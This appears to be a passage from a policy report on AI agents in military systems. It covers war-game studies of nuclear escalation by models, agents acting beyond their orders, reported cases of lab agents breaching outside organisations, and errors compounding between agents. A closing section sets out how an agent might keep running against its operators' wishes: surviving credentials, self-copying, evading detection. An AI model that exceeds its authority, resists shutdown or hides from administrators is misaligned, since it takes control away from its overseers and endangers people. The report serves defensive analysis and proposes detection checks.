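The two studies' findings on nuclear use differ sharply, largely because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers to separate questions, while Payne counted whole games and included any game with a nuclear strike on at least one turn. If each of 30 turns had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 45 percent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³⁰). The rest of the gap probably comes from the game's design. It was a contest with a winner, the leaders had personalities, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again.

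Neither study compared the models with people facing the same choices, so they don't show whether human leaders would have been more cautious. The multiple-choice format also left out ordinary options such as asking for more information. In a smaller check that allowed models to reject all the listed options, they did so in 19 percent of escalation answers. Testers therefore can't use the figures to predict what a command system would recommend, but they have good reason to repeat each question and vary the deadline, country and wording.

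### An agent that exceeds its authority

If an AI agent's account permissions are wider than its commander's orders, the agent can do things that nobody meant to allow. Suppose a logistics agent has orders only to recommend fuel deliveries, but its account also lets it dispatch them. If it detects a shortage and sends the trucks, the host system records a normal action by an authorised account and raises no alarm.

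The sign of trouble is a mismatch between the agent's actions and the commander's orders. Security staff who look only for refused requests will miss it, because the host allowed every request. To detect it, somebody has to write down the agent's intended limits in a form that software can compare with the log.

Many small actions can also add up to a large one. Moving one drone is easy to reverse, but moving 100 may reveal a planned attack. Sahoo suggests giving each action a score between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to undo, and pausing the agent when the total reaches a limit. With a limit of 5 and a score of 0.05 for each drone, the agent would have to stop for approval after the hundredth move. The commander would need a lower limit to stop the agent before its moves could reveal the attack.

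Authority can change even if an agent's permissions do not. When another country's system joins a coalition network, agents may begin to exchange information with it under different rules on secrecy and the use of force. Richard and colleagues point out that this could happen without any national authority deciding which agents should now communicate with each other.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

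These are the clearest observed cases of agents acting outside their limits, and they happened at companies with considerable expertise in such tests. The nearest known military case is the disputed report of a coding agent on NIPRNet, allegedly given access by a contractor.

### Errors passed between agents

When one AI agent uses another's output, a guess can turn into an accepted fact. Suppose a naval agent is 60 percent confident that a contact is a fishing vessel. It shares the label with two allied ships, whose own agents copy it into their reports. The naval agent then finds those reports and treats them as independent confirmation.

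If an agent is 60 percent confident that a contact is a fishing vessel, and assumes that a report of a fishing vessel is four times as likely when the contact is one, the first such report raises its confidence to 86 percent and the second to 96 percent. No sensor has provided new information, and the contact could still be a minelayer. Intelligence services call this problem circular reporting, and it affects human analysts too.

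Rising confidence without a new observation is a warning sign. As with labels in the Army's shared data layer, software can detect this only if each agent passes on the original source of every record. An agent that summarises three reports in one paragraph may drop their sources.

Richard and colleagues cite research suggesting that whether an error grows or fades depends more on the connections between agents than on the original error. Agents that share a memory are a particular problem because one false entry can change them all together. A supervisor who compares their answers will then find that they all agree, so the comparison won't reveal the error.

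Sahoo describes a more extreme possibility, in which an enemy compromises one agent and its odd behavior makes the other agents defensive and less willing to accept corrections. They then look odd too, which triggers further defensive reactions until the commander loses control of the group. This is conjecture, although the first steps would be easy to test in a simulator.

### Could a system keep running against its operators' wishes?

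The most serious claim is that an AI system could keep running on military computers after the people responsible for it tried to stop it. Barrett and colleagues draw on a distinction between *active* loss of control, in which the AI undermines human control, and *passive* loss, in which people stop exercising that control.

The active version would need an agent whose behaviour favoured staying in operation, perhaps because a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. It would also need all of the following:

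- **Computing power.** A large model needs powerful chips, which are expensive and few in number on most military sites. A small model could run on many more machines but would probably be less capable of avoiding its operators.
- **Credentials.** The agent would need access that survived the operators' attempt to revoke it. An account of its own with narrow permissions would give it little to work with.
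- **A way to copy or restart itself.** A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A fast data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second could move that in about seven minutes, but a ship's 10-megabit satellite link would need more than four days. The agent's instructions and memory may be far smaller, however, and another installed copy of the same model could run them.
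- **A failure of detection.** Administrators would have to miss the copying, the use of credentials and the continuing load on the chips, or notice them too late.

If each of these four conditions had an independent 10 percent chance of being met, all four would be met only once in 10,000 cases. But one mistake could satisfy several of them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the agent has an administrator's account, and that with the account it has an independent 50 percent chance of meeting each of the other three conditions. The chance of meeting all four is then 1.25 percent, or 125 times as high. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the main point of disagreement. People who think the danger is remote tend to count several separate barriers, while those who worry more suspect that the barriers would fail together.

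The early NGC2 prototype is a reason to take the second view seriously, because it combined excessive access with missing logs.

Running on military computers could make the problem worse in other ways. Secrecy means fewer people can examine the system, and a supplier that might recognise strange behaviour can't see the logs. Forward units can be out of contact when headquarters sends an order to stop. Links to weapons or targeting would make each extra hour of operation more dangerous, even if the agent could only influence what people saw.

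On the other hand, an air gap makes it much harder for an agent to copy itself to outside computers or get help from them. An agent aboard a single ship would have few other computers to copy itself to. Armed forces also guard their server rooms, keep inventories of their equipment, and can order someone to cut the power. Many military networks restrict accounts more tightly than a typical company's network does, and specialist teams search them for intruders.

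These protections depend on how a particular site works. An air gap confines an agent but does not remove it, and it also keeps outside experts away. Cutting the power works only if the crew knows every machine the agent is running on. An agent could therefore more plausibly act to keep itself running in a large classified cloud, with many model installations and fast connections between them, than on an isolated ship. No such case is publicly known in either setting, and evidence that agents can exceed their limits shows only part of what one would require.

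Passive persistence needs none of the four conditions. Barrett and colleagues list dependence as a reason controllers may not take a system offline even when they recognise that they should. They may want to avoid disruption, face pressure from powerful supporters, or want to protect the reputation of officials who backed the project. The Pentagon kept using Claude for months after calling it an unacceptable risk, but this is only a partial example because officials chose the timetable and Claude did nothing to resist removal. This form of persistence is much more likely in the near future, and better network security would not prevent it.

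Operators could look for both forms during a planned shutdown. Afterwards, administrators would check whether any chips were still running the model, whether anyone or anything had used the agent's old credentials, and whether entries were still appearing under its name. They would also record which staff asked for the agent back, and how soon.
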